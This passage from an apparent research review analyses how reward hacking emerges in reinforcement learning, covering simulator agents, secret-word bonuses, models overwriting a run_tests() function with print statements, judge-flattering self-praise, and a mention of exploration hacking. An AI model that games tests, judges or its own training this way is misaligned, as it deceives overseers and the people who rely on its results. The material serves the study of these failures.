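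The developers of ProRL, a recipe for unusually long reinforcement learning, claimed that such training can substantially expand what a model can solve in areas where the base model is weak. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on ProRL, retested its models with up to 16,384 attempts per question in *The Invisible Leash?*. The second version solved 48 questions that the base model had missed, but missed 175 that the base model had solved. Much of the apparent progress came from making solutions the base model could already produce more likely. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, one version's single-attempt success rose from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts the base model also solved them all. On a few other kinds of puzzle, the trained model kept its lead at every number of attempts tested. Training does seem able to expand what a model can solve, but in these models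 such gains were much rarer than losses.

Wu and colleagues also point out that a language model gives every possible response some probability, however small. A response that was "never sampled" therefore only failed to appear in a certain number of attempts, and training may be able to raise its probability from negligible to noticeable.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: rotating the digits and adding three to the first digit. Each model could carry out either operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test problems that required a sequence of both, even with 64 attempts at each problem. After identical GRPO training, two of the models still solved none, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, succeeded in 48% of attempts.

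Qu found that before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. It had solved none of the test problems in 9,600 attempts. For the two models that failed to learn, 100 worked examples of combined operations raised the initial success rates to about 5% or 6%, and GRPO then raised them to 45% and 31%.

The models that failed to learn had every component skill but never received a reward for combining them. A coding agent could know how to find a test file, edit Python and run a script, yet never combine these skills into an override. But the Gemma results show that an audit can miss a behaviour that occurs just often enough for training to start reinforcing it, especially if the audit and the training run use different prompts. Testing skills one at a time can also mislead, as some of Qu's models could use the second operation within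 a full solution but almost always failed when asked to perform it alone.

### How reach moves during training

The discovery arithmetic held the policy fixed, but every update changes the policy, including the parts of its behaviour that nobody has yet observed.

If a policy were a table with a separate entry for each response to each prompt, an update from one prompt would leave responses to all other prompts alone. A language model uses the same parameters for everything it writes. Raising the probability of one rollout therefore changes the probabilities of others, on the same prompt and elsewhere. For a behaviour *z* that the policy has not sampled on some prompt x′, a small update changes the log-probability by about

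Δ log π(*z* | x′) ≈ η Σ A_i ∇ log π(y_i | x) · ∇ log π(*z* | x′)

where η is the learning rate. The dot product is positive if the parameter changes that favour the sampled rollout y_i also tend to favour *z*. Rewarding y_i then makes *z* more probable, although *z* itself has never earned anything. If the dot product is negative, rewarding y_i makes *z* less probable.

This is probably how Gemma went from isolated successes on six training problems to succeeding in nearly half its attempts on unseen problems. It also means the policy can use an override it found on one programming problem on the others without rediscovering it each time.

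An exploit can also come within reach when training reinforces a step that is useful for honest work, such as reading the tests to debug. Suppose the coding agent opens the test file in one rollout in a thousand, and copies the expected outputs in one in a thousand of those rollouts. It then hard-codes outputs this way in one rollout in a million. If training raises the rate of opening the file to one in two, and the agent is no more likely to copy the outputs once the file is open, hard-coding becomes about 500 times more common before training has rewarded it once. It now occurs once in 2,000 rollouts, or about once every eight training steps.

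Some experiments on reasoning show growth of this kind. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied puzzles in which a model must combine given numbers into a target value. They drew each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, the model solved puzzles with tree shapes absent from training, which suggests that it was reusing the smaller calculations. The model mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on problems built by joining two others reached 69% accuracy on problems built from three, compared with 40% after training on the original problems alone.

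Other experiments found that training extended models' abilities only narrowly. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills separately and found that they usually failed on problems that required both. Accuracy on problems that called for a qualitatively new strategy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found little transfer from basic skills to tasks that also required an operation the model had not practised. These results suggest that an exploit is more likely to appear late in training if it recombines things the policy already does than if it requires a new skill. However, all these studies reward correct answers, so they don't test whether learning one exploit makes another more likely. Some of the fine-tuning experiments described later address that question.

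Even with the same reward function, the starting policy can also influence whether training moves towards sound reasoning or a shortcut. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves this for a simplified model that solves a task in steps. If the starting policy is likely enough to choose the right step, training strengthens that choice. If it is not, flawed reasoning that sometimes gives the right answer can earn more reward on average, and training can strengthen that instead.

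Outside help can expand the range of problems a model can solve much faster than reinforcement learning alone. Before each of three rounds of training, Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of its ability, using solutions from a stronger model. Averaged over five models, this method raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

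Training can also shrink the range of behaviours a model produces. The ProRL model no longer solved 175 questions that the base model had solved at least once. As training concentrates probability on the responses that earn the most reward, a rare behaviour may disappear before it has earned any. An exploit that starts at a rate of one in 10,000 might therefore never become common, even though a fixed policy would be expected to produce it several times. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines and studies the possibility that a policy could alter what it explores in order to influence the result of its own training.

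## Simulator experiments that vary an agent's actions, size and training time

A simple way to test whether an agent's abilities affect which reward exploits it finds is to keep a flawed reward fixed, change what the agent can do, and train it again. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) were the first to do this systematically, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. Earlier evidence was mostly single cases like the upturned Lego block. The agents in the 2022 study were neural networks trained from scratch in simulators, so they could not have learned to exploit rewards in earlier training.

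### Four simulators and nine proxy rewards

In the traffic simulator, the agent sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among cars that follow a standard model of human driving. In one version, cars merge onto a highway from an on-ramp, and in another, four lanes narrow to one. In the COVID simulator, restrictions are set at one of five levels, and the agent decides each day whether to raise, lower or keep the level. It sees test results but not the true number of infections. In Riverraid, an Atari game, the agent flies a plane over a river and has 18 possible actions. In the glucose simulator, it chooses an insulin dose every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes.

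Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxy rewards for these simulators and sorted the errors into three types. In a *misweighting* error, the proxy measures the right things but weights them wrongly, such as giving gentle acceleration too little weight relative to commute time. In an *ontological* error, the proxy uses the wrong quantity to measure the right concept, such as mean velocity instead of mean commute time. In a *scope* error, the proxy covers too small an area. For example, if a city monitors only its highways, an agent can improve the figures by pushing congestion onto local streets.

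They then varied four abilities that together determine an agent's optimization power, which they define as "the effective search space of policies the agent has access to". They trained every agent on the proxy reward and measured the true reward separately.

| Ability increased | Where | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model capacity (number of parameters) | All nine proxies | Generally rose | Fell for five proxies, abruptly for four of them |
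| Training time | Riverraid, misweighted proxy | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |
| Action resolution | Traffic, ontological proxy | Roughly constant | Fell |
| Accuracy of observations | COVID, ontological proxy | No clear change | Fell slightly |

The evidence on capacity covers all nine proxies, and the largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulator. Each of the other three results comes from only one simulator and one proxy.

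In the Riverraid experiment on training time, the true reward measured survival and smooth movement, and the proxy gave smoothness too little weight. Early training improved both rewards, presumably because a plane that crashes does badly on either. Further training raised the proxy reward but lowered the true reward. In the COVID experiment, Pan and colleagues improved the agent's observations by testing more of the population at random. The proxy counted infections and the severity of restrictions, while the true reward also included the political cost of restrictions.

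### The car that never merges

Pan and colleagues use the term *phase transition* for an abrupt fall in true reward that comes with a change in behaviour. The clearest one occurred at the on-ramp, where the true reward was for low mean commute time and the proxy reward was for high mean velocity.

The smaller networks learned to merge. A merging car makes the cars behind it slow down a little, but all the cars get through. The larger networks learned to stop the self-driving car on the ramp and leave it there, so traffic on the highway never had to slow down.

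An example with invented numbers shows why the proxy rewarded this. Suppose there are 20 cars on a kilometre of highway and one on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all 21 travel at 20 metres per second, so the mean velocity is 20 and each trip takes 50 seconds. If it stays on the ramp, the other 20 travel at 25 metres per second, and the mean velocity of all 21 cars rises to 23.8. But if the stationary car waits for ten minutes, the mean commute time rises to 67 seconds. The proxy gives each car's velocity equal weight, so one stationary car lowers the mean only slightly, whereas that car's commute time can grow without limit.

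The COVID simulator had a similar transition. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before infections were visible, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward fell because restrictions without an obvious reason are politically damaging.

A larger network therefore switched to a different policy instead of just carrying out the smaller network's policy better, which is why Pan and colleagues warn that extrapolating from weaker agents can miss reward hacking. The word "transition" may suggest a sharper boundary than the data can establish. Pan and colleagues tested a limited number of network sizes, so a drop that looks sudden between two neighbouring sizes could be gradual on a finer scale.

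### Finer control with the same reward

The experiment on action resolution bears most directly on whether the behaviours available to an agent affect what it exploits. The traffic agent outputs an acceleration, which Pan and colleagues rounded to the nearest multiple of a step size, ε, before passing it to the simulator. With an ε of 1, the agent can use only whole-number accelerations, and reducing ε to 0.5 adds the values halfway between them. They kept the proxy reward and network size the same throughout.

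As ε became smaller, giving the agent finer control, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant and the true reward fell. If finer control had let the agent reach an exploit that the proxy scored higher, the proxy reward should have risen. The policies learned with finer control earned little or no extra proxy reward, so the proxy alone cannot explain why agents learned them. This supports the reach account, at least for one proxy in one simulator.

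It is less clear how the finer actions led to worse policies. An agent with a coarse set of accelerations can also brake firmly enough to stop a car on a ramp, so finer control probably did not introduce that exploit. Finer control may have allowed some subtler way of driving, but Pan and colleagues discuss the trend in rewards and not the driving that produced it.

Rounding also affects how often an agent tries new actions. An agent with a continuous output usually explores by adding random variation to it. For example, an agent might currently favour an acceleration of 0 and add variation with a standard deviation of 0.2. With an ε of 1, the car changes speed only when the variation exceeds 0.5 in either direction, about 1.2% of the time. With an ε of 0.1, it changes speed about 80% of the time. The agent with finer control therefore has more actions available and also tries unfamiliar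 ones far more often. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to add the actions that a particular exploit needs while holding constant the rate at which the agent tries new ones.

### When more ability did no harm

For four of the nine proxies, the true reward did not fall as the networks grew. One of these was in Riverraid, a game in which a plane scores points by destroying enemies. Pan and colleagues used the game score as the true reward, and their proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. The larger networks shot less, but their scores rose because they steered better, survived much longer and collected points for passing checkpoints. Greater ability is harmful only if the behaviours it adds raise the proxy and lower the true reward.

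In the same experiment, some agents found an exploit that had no obvious connection with their size. They triggered a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level while the game's clock keeps running, so they stayed alive indefinitely without firing a shot. This is a small piece of evidence, but the reward alone can't easily explain why only some agents found the bug, since all of them had the same proxy reward and the same 18 actions.

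Some of the five harmful cases are debatable examples of hacking. In the glucose simulator, the proxy reward was for keeping the patient's medical risk low, and the larger networks did lower it, but they used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, the extra insulin cost more than the visits it prevented. Pan and colleagues defined the true reward as the expected cost to a patient who cannot easily afford treatment, but a patient with good insurance might consider the same policy a success.

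Pan and colleagues measured how the proxy and true rewards correlated over 30 rollouts, both early in training and when the proxy reward was highest. Only the velocity-based proxy in the on-ramp example, which opens the paper, correlated negatively with the true reward. The other proxies correlated positively, most of them strongly, and agents still exploited some of them. A designer who checked the correlation first would have caught the stationary car but could have missed the other exploits.

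### Separating competence from exploration

This design is strong because it holds the incentive fixed. If agents trained on the same proxy in the same simulator behave differently, the reward's flaws cannot fully explain their behaviour. The result counts against any version of the reward account in which the exploit can be predicted from the reward function alone.

The larger network may have produced the stationary car because it can represent more complicated policies, or because it learned faster and, as its policy improved, visited different situations and tried different actions in them. The result does not show which. The second explanation seems more likely, because braking is about the simplest thing a network can output and even the smallest network could presumably have done it. One could test this by training a small network to imitate the large network's policy. If the small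 network learned to stop the car by imitation, it was already capable of the exploit, and ordinary training had failed to find it.

Training time has the same problem, because more steps give an agent more chances to find an exploit, as the discovery arithmetic showed, and also make it better at the behaviours it has already found. The later fall in true reward in Riverraid may therefore come from new behaviour or from more skilful use of old behaviour.

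The study also can't supply a threshold for other systems. The transitions occurred at particular network sizes, for particular proxies, in a few simulators, and nothing suggests that the parameter count at which a traffic agent stops merging carries over to a coding agent. All the agents learned from scratch, so the study doesn't show how much existing habits matter.

### Hide-and-seek and a long wait

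An older experiment better shows how long an unexpected behaviour can take to appear. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. At each time step, the hiders received a reward of 1 if all of them were out of the seekers' sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. The agents could grab, move and lock boxes and ramps in the arena, but they received no direct reward for using them.

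| Total episodes, approximately | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb in |
| 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |

The last behaviour, box surfing, depends on a quirk of the simulator. An agent's movement action applies a force to its body whether or not it is touching the ground. If it grabs the box it is standing on and then moves, the box moves with it. Agents could do this from the first episode. The researchers had expected locking the ramps to be the last strategy to emerge, and Quanta Magazine reports that they had predicted hiding, chasing and forts but not surfing. OpenAI writes in its post about the work that it did not know the environment supported some of the strategies.

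Surfing became useful only after the hiders began to lock the ramps away, because until then the seekers could push a ramp up to the shelter. The 380 million episodes are therefore not the waiting time for a random discovery, since surfing was both possible and worth finding for only about 270 million of them. When the locking began, the seekers also already knew how to climb ramps, so they needed fewer new steps.

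Besides the number of episodes, batch size and variety in the arena affected which strategies the agents learned. Baker and colleagues normally used batches of 64,000 short stretches of play for each update. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, the agents did not learn to lock the ramps within the episodes allowed. Agents went through all six stages of strategy when the arena had randomly placed walls, but only the first two when it had no walls and fixed starting positions.

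Box surfing is also an imperfect example of reward hacking, because it exploits a flaw in the physics, not in the reward. The seekers earned reward for seeing the hiders, and a surfing seeker does see them. Pan and colleagues recount a clearer example, which the designers had to fix. Without a penalty for leaving the play area, the hiders learned to run away forever.

### Recent work in simple environments

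Researchers have continued to use the simulators from 2022, mainly to test remedies for reward hacking. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested their reward-repair method on them, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the traffic and pandemic simulators with reference policies that imitate existing drivers and lockdown plans. These papers are about correcting or withstanding a bad proxy, and they contain little about how an agent's abilities affect what it exploits.

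Çağatan and Zhao (2026) come closer to answering that question in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They converted AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of small grid-based tests, into text and used GRPO to train four sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The prompt showed the model the grid, its own symbol and four possible moves, but not the goal.

In the Boat Race test, the intended task is to complete laps of a small track, and the agent earns proxy reward for each step onto an arrow tile in the right direction. Before training, all four models did badly, with average proxy rewards between −24 and −36 and hidden (true) rewards between −23 and −29. Training taught them to step on and off the same arrow tile. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reached a proxy reward of about 22 with a hidden reward near 0, although the 14-billion run stopped before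 it fully converged.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a failure of exploration. The models could read the grid well enough to find the nearest reward immediately, GRPO reinforced that behaviour, and the models never sampled a policy that completed laps. On this account, the exploit was easier to find than the honest solution, which is the reverse of the usual worry.

Their figures suggest that the incentive was weaker than they imply. They describe the lap-completing policy as globally optimal and estimate the maximum proxy reward at about 50, but that estimate comes from the original tests, which did not use their limit of 50 steps per episode. A much larger model that completed laps without any training earned a proxy reward of only 24 and a hidden reward of 48. The back-and-forth exploit earned almost the same proxy reward as laps, 22 compared with 24, so the policy would plausibly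 settle on whichever behaviour it sampled first. As with the traffic agent's finer control, the true reward differed greatly while the proxy reward barely changed.

Whether a model is told the goal also matters. When Çağatan and Zhao told one large untrained model to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22. They did not repeat the training with that instruction, so the trained models might have sampled laps if they had been told to complete them.

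The second test with a flawed proxy, Absent Supervisor, has a short path through a tile that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. Greater model size lowered the true reward in the on-ramp example, but not here. After training, the true reward was near zero for the smaller models, about 10 for two of the three runs at 7 billion parameters, and about 25 at 14 billion. But the proxy reward also rose, from about 25 at 7 billion to about 40 at 14 billion, so the gap between the two rewards stayed at around 15.

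Several attempts to widen exploration failed. Prompts that encouraged the model to look for alternatives only delayed the exploit in Absent Supervisor. Giving the model a longer record of its own moves made no difference, and neither did an algorithm that assigns credit to individual steps. A small bonus for randomness in the model's choice of words had no useful effect, and a bonus ten times larger made its output incoherent. Varying individual words at random is evidently a poor way to discover a plan that takes many consistent moves.

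A similar failure occurred in a test whose proxy and true rewards are identical. In Island Navigation, the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water, and it loses a point for each step. Most of the trained models learned to head for the water, because drowning early loses fewer points than wandering without finding the goal. One of the three 14-billion-parameter runs found the goal and scored almost perfectly.

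## Language model experiments with a planted flaw in the reward

In these experiments, researchers take a reward that works reasonably well and add one known loophole, such as a bonus for a certain word or a test function that the model can overwrite, without telling the model. Because they know what the exploit looks like, they can count how often it appears in the model's responses before training and at every step. They can then use the original reward to measure how much the exploit harms performance. When a model exploits a flaw that nobody planted, researchers usually have to work out afterwards which flaw it is using and when it began.

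Researchers who plant a flaw in a reward tend to choose one that a small model will find within a few hours, because a run without hacking gives them little to study. Their experiments can therefore show what speeds up or delays an exploit, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

### A secret bonus for one word

*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a post by Prime Intellect, which sells AI training services, describes a very simple planted flaw. The company trained the billion-parameter model Llama-3.2-1B for 100 steps. The reward was a weighted average of a visible score for the task in the prompt and a hidden score, which was 1 if the response contained a secret word and 0 otherwise.

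In one set of runs, the prompt asked for a story about an ancient forest, and each run had a different secret word.

| Secret word | Responses with the word before training | Expected number per step (128 responses) | Steps until half the responses had the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 |
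| Midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 107 | 0 |

The word "Tuesday" became about 300 times more common, although it has nothing to do with forests. Prime Intellect concludes that there is "no rarity floor" for exploits and that a low starting frequency only delays them.

At a probability of 0.16%, the policy would have written "Tuesday" about 20 times during the run even if it had never changed. A word with a probability of one in a million would have had only about a 1% chance of appearing at all. The runs therefore show that training can amplify an exploit the policy samples every few steps, but they don't show what happens to one it hardly ever samples. The degenerate answers that Lyu and colleagues studied were much rarer than "Tuesday", and none became common even with six times as many rollouts.

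The company also suggests that training will eventually amplify any pattern with a nonzero probability. Since a language model gives every possible response some probability, this would mean that training eventually finds every exploit that increases the reward, which a 100-step run is too short to establish.

The starting frequencies are uncertain too. All six are multiples of 1/640, so they probably come from 640 sample responses, and "Tuesday" may have appeared in only one of them. In that case its true frequency could be anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%, and the order of the three rarest words is unreliable.

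The table suggests that the relationship between frequency and time steepens below 1%, although Prime Intellect describes it as flattening there. From "whisper" down to "midnight", each halving of the starting frequency adds about three steps. From "copper" to "Tuesday", a single halving adds more than 55 steps. This is roughly what one would expect if an exploit's first few doublings take the longest. But rarity may not be the only reason, because a forest story can easily include a copper key, whereas "Tuesday" needs a different sort of story.

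A secret word is also an unusually easy exploit, because the model can write any word when told to and adding one barely interferes with the story. This helps isolate the effect of frequency, but an exploit such as overriding a test file takes several correct steps. The learning rate of 0.0001 was high, so each reward may have changed the policy more than it would have at a lower rate.

The post gives one result per word and reports no repeat runs, although, according to the post, an experiment costs $0.64 and takes half an hour. It also launches a programme of free credits for small experiments on Prime Intellect's own training service, so the company has a commercial interest in showing that cheap runs give clear results. That is no reason to think the numbers are wrong, and the company has released the environment so that others can check them.

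Rewarding "Tuesday" also changed how often the model used words that were not rewarded in that run. "Iron" rose by 20 percentage points, "ocean" by 8 and "midnight" by 7, apparently because the model had moved towards more adventurous stories. "Ocean" had started at under 1%, so a bonus for it would now have applied to many more responses. This is a direct example, though from only one run, of one exploit making another easier to find. Rewarding "copper" had almost no such effect.

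### Competition from the visible task

In its other experiments, Prime Intellect used prompts with a list of requirements that a program can check, such as writing exactly five sentences without commas. The secret word was "silver". The prompts and the hidden bonus stayed the same, and only the calculation of the visible score changed.

| How the visible score was calculated | Visible score during training | Steps until half the responses had "silver" |
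|---|---|---|
| Pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Pass the easiest check | 1 from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one check | 1 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The exploit spread fastest where the model could not improve its visible score, because the task was too hard or because it already had full marks. GRPO's advantage formula explains why. Suppose the hidden score makes up 20% of the reward and one response in a group of eight contains "silver". If all eight have the same visible score, only the word makes their rewards differ, and it raises that response's advantage by 2.8. If half the responses pass the visible task and half fail, the word raises it by only 0.4 to 0.5, because the visible score accounts for most of the variation in reward.

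The five settings differed in how much the model could gain from honest work. The starting frequency of "silver" was presumably the same in all of them, so it cannot explain why onset took twice as long in one as in another, and neither can the bonus. Smaller differences in onset time mean little, because a separate run that appears to use the same settings as the 58-step run took 64 steps.

Two attempts to discourage the exploit backfired. Adding a requirement that no word contain the letter "v", which "silver" breaks, made the model adopt "silver" more readily. Prime Intellect suggests that this was because the requirement made the visible score harder to raise. Instructing the model not to write about metals or metallic colours made the exploit start earlier, at step 41 instead of step 64, and at step 53 instead of step 66 in a model with 3 billion parameters.

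The company tentatively suggests that mentioning metals made the model more likely to produce the word "silver". If so, the instruction raised the exploit's propensity, and counting uses of "silver" under each prompt before training could have confirmed this. A third instruction told the model that it could optimise for any scoring pattern, and the results were inconsistent. Onset came at step 51 in the smaller model, but the larger one did not adopt the word within 100 steps.

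### Overwriting the tests

Other experiments plant a loophole much like the coding agent's override. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) and *SimHack* (2026), a study of forecasting, both use programming problems from the website LeetCode. The model earns 3 points if its program passes the tests and 0.5 if it compiles. The grader runs the tests by calling a function named run_tests(), but any function with that name in the model's answer replaces the real one.

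In an earlier version of this environment, Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, overwrote the tests or tried to in 0.09% of its attempts before training. With no countermeasures, it found the loophole after roughly 80 to 100 steps of GRPO. After 200 steps, it passed by overwriting the tests on about 79% of held-out problems, averaged over three runs with different random seeds. On another 14%, it solved the problem and overwrote the tests anyway. After training on the same problems without the loophole, it almost never did either.

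At 256 attempts per step, a rate of 0.09% means about one override every four steps. The first override therefore came early, and slow early growth must have taken up most of the 80 to 100 steps. This may be why the onset did not vary more.

Some of these overrides may have begun as a misunderstanding of the function's purpose. When the prompt explained the function in more detail, the model still learned to overwrite the tests, but the final rate was only about 21%, based on a single run.

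Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used nearly the same setup, with the same points, learning rate and number of attempts per step. They trained two models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, choosing ones released before this kind of reinforcement learning became a standard part of development, so that earlier training of that kind would not affect the results. Both models went through three stages, in each of five runs with different seeds:

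1. For about the first ten steps, many attempts replaced the test function, but with one that contained real tests. The model's own program usually failed them, so the replacement earned little.
2. Until about step 25, the models mostly stopped replacing the tests and tried to solve the problems, with limited success.
3. After that, they replaced the tests again, this time with print statements that could not fail. By the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked in 99.9% of its attempts on held-out problems and Llama in 78.9%.

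Wu and Tang call the first stage failed hacking. But a conscientious programmer might also write a function full of real tests, so those attempts may not have been efforts to cheat. They still made the exploit easier to find, because a model that often writes its own test function needs to change only the contents to get full marks.

This makes the starting propensity hard to define. Replacing the tests was common from the first step, but the version that reliably earned the reward was presumably much rarer. An audit could report either rate, and the resulting forecasts would be very different. The frequent early replacements may also explain why these models were hacking after about 25 steps, compared with 80 to 100 for Qwen3-4B. However, the models and prompts also differed.

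Wu and Tang suggest that the second stage taught the models what a passing answer looks like, and so led them to the better exploit. A simpler explanation is that a few attempts used print statements by chance, earned full marks and became more common, while honest solutions were too rare to compete.

Their other experiments support the claim about competition. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to replacing the tests, but Llama, which solved fewer, did. The researchers then limited how many correct solutions out of 256 attempts could contribute to each update, with limits ranging from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner both models took up the exploit. This is good evidence that exploits spread more easily when honest solutions receive little reinforcement, because the limit reduced that reinforcement without changing the exploit or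 the starting policy.

### Discovering a judge's bias and exploiting it

A coding exploit either passes the tests or fails, but a judge that grades essays or medical advice can score responses slightly higher for an irrelevant feature. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment called CHERRL for studying such biases one at a time. One judge produces the clean score by grading the response against a list of criteria. A second judge only checks for a chosen feature, and the response gets a bonus of 0.5 if it has that feature.

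They tested four biases. A *lexical* bias favours certain words, a *tone* bias favours warm closing phrases, a *self-praise* bias favours responses that commend themselves, and a *format* bias favours a three-part structure. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on VerInstruct, a set of writing tasks with detailed instructions, and on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. Hacking occurred in six of the eight settings, all except tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench.

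The exploits hurt the model's performance. Training with the clean judge alone raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. A language model also assigns the clean score, but when two of the researchers graded a sample by hand, their scores differed from the judge's by only about 0.1 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Wang and colleagues distinguish a bias's *discoverability* (how soon hacking begins) from its *exploitability* (how fast hacking grows afterwards). They date the onset of hacking to the step when the total reward has diverged from the clean score and the exploit has become common among the highest-scoring responses. "Common" means 15% to 30% of those responses, depending on the threshold, so the policy must have sampled the exploit well before the onset.

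They propose that a bias is easier to discover if the feature tends to occur in good responses. To measure this, they calculate an odds ratio from the first 60 steps:

OR = (odds of the feature among successful responses) / (odds of the feature among unsuccessful ones)

If 20% of successful responses and 30% of unsuccessful ones have a three-part structure, the odds are 0.25 and 0.43, and their ratio is 0.58. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio below 1 means the feature is more typical of unsuccessful responses.

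| Dataset | Bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 1.09 | 116 |

Within each dataset, the higher the ratio, the earlier hacking began. A random order would produce this pattern in both datasets one time in 36. But this is a correlation across six runs, and it excludes the two settings in which hacking never began.

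The pattern also looks weaker when the size of the bonus changes. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and conclude that the pattern holds at every size, but their figures do not support this. With a bonus of 0.3, the lexical bias on HealthBench had a ratio of 0.79 and an onset at step 133, while the format bias on VerInstruct had a ratio of 0.88 and an onset at step 316. With a bonus of 1.0, the ratios were 0.87 and 0.95 and the onsets were at steps 70 and 262. At both sizes, the bias with the lower ratio took hold much earlier, though the difference in datasets may also have had an effect. In both settings, onset came earlier with the larger bonus.

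The odds ratio also seems too close to 1 to explain such long delays. Suppose responses without self-praise succeed half the time. With a ratio of 0.53, responses with self-praise would succeed about 35% of the time. If success were worth a full point, self-praise would lose 0.15 points on average and earn a bonus of 0.5, so training should reinforce it as soon as it appears. A low starting frequency could more easily explain a delay of 400 steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that rarity prevented hacking in the other two settings, but they did not measure how often the features appeared there.

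Their evidence on exploitability is about whether the model can carry out the exploit. They asked the untrained model to produce each feature and had the biased judge check 300 responses per bias. The model succeeded in 100% of responses for the lexical bias, 99% for tone and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for format. Format was also the only exploit that grew slowly after onset in training. It took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of the highest-scoring responses, whatever the size of the bonus, while the lexical exploit on HealthBench went from 20% to 60% in 18 to 29 steps.

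An exploit would plausibly spread slowly if the model often fails to carry it out, but only one of the four features was hard to produce. A model that succeeds 66% of the time should still earn plenty of rewards, so its failures may not fully explain the slow spread. Discoverability and speed of growth are also not fully separate. The format exploit had reached 20% by step 171, long before its official onset at step 301, so its apparently poor discoverability may partly reflect its slow growth.

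### Exploits that training did not adopt

Experiments that fail to produce hacking can show which conditions are not enough to cause it. The EleutherAI post *Investigating reward hacking* describes an environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Reinforcement learning produced less hacking than the group had expected. The group suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry hacking over from one coding problem to the next. In the LeetCode environment, Qwen3-4B did not have to transfer much between problems, because the same override works on all of them.

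A LessWrong post, *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, reports seven failed attempts to get a model to exploit a flawed reward. The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, played the word-guessing game Wordle with 156 possible secret words. It had already learned to play reasonably well by imitating a scripted player. The true reward was for solving games quickly, and the proxy reward gave points for correct letters. The model could exploit the proxy by putting off solving the game to keep collecting points for letters.

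In the early attempts, the exploit was worth only 0.03 to 0.04 points more than good play, and some of the trained models became better at the game. The researcher then added up the points from every turn and gave more for a correct letter in the wrong place, so stalling could earn about 1.2 points more than solving the game quickly. The starting policy already played long games, and these earned more. Two-turn games averaged 1.06 points, and six-turn games averaged 2.00. Training still did not produce lasting reward hacking, even after the researcher removed the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

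This seems to contradict the claim that an exploit will come to dominate if the policy samples it and the reward function rewards it. But the runs appear to have been very short. The researcher describes training on 100 groups of eight games, or 800 games in all, whereas the LeetCode runs had 51,200 attempts. The game runs also used only one small model and a single seed.

In the sixth attempt, the exploit seemed to appear and then disappear. The average game length rose to 5.38 and then 6 turns between groups 60 and 80, and was back at 3.75 by group 100. All three figures are multiples of one eighth, after rounding, so each is probably the average of a single group of eight games with the same secret word. The starting policy already averaged about five turns in a larger test, so the rise and fall may be due to chance.

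The model could learn the exploit by imitation, although seven rounds of reinforcement learning had failed to establish it. The researcher wrote a scripted player that collected points without solving the game, and fine-tuned the model on 16,000 of its moves. The resulting policy had a proxy score of 0.52 and solved only 12.5% of its games, whereas the starting policy scored about 0.39 and solved more than half.

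## Fine-tuning experiments that bring an exploit within reach

Fine-tuning taught the Wordle model its exploit. Other researchers have fine-tuned models before reinforcement learning. They keep the reward the same, change what a model has learned beforehand, and see whether reinforcement learning then finds an exploit it would otherwise miss.

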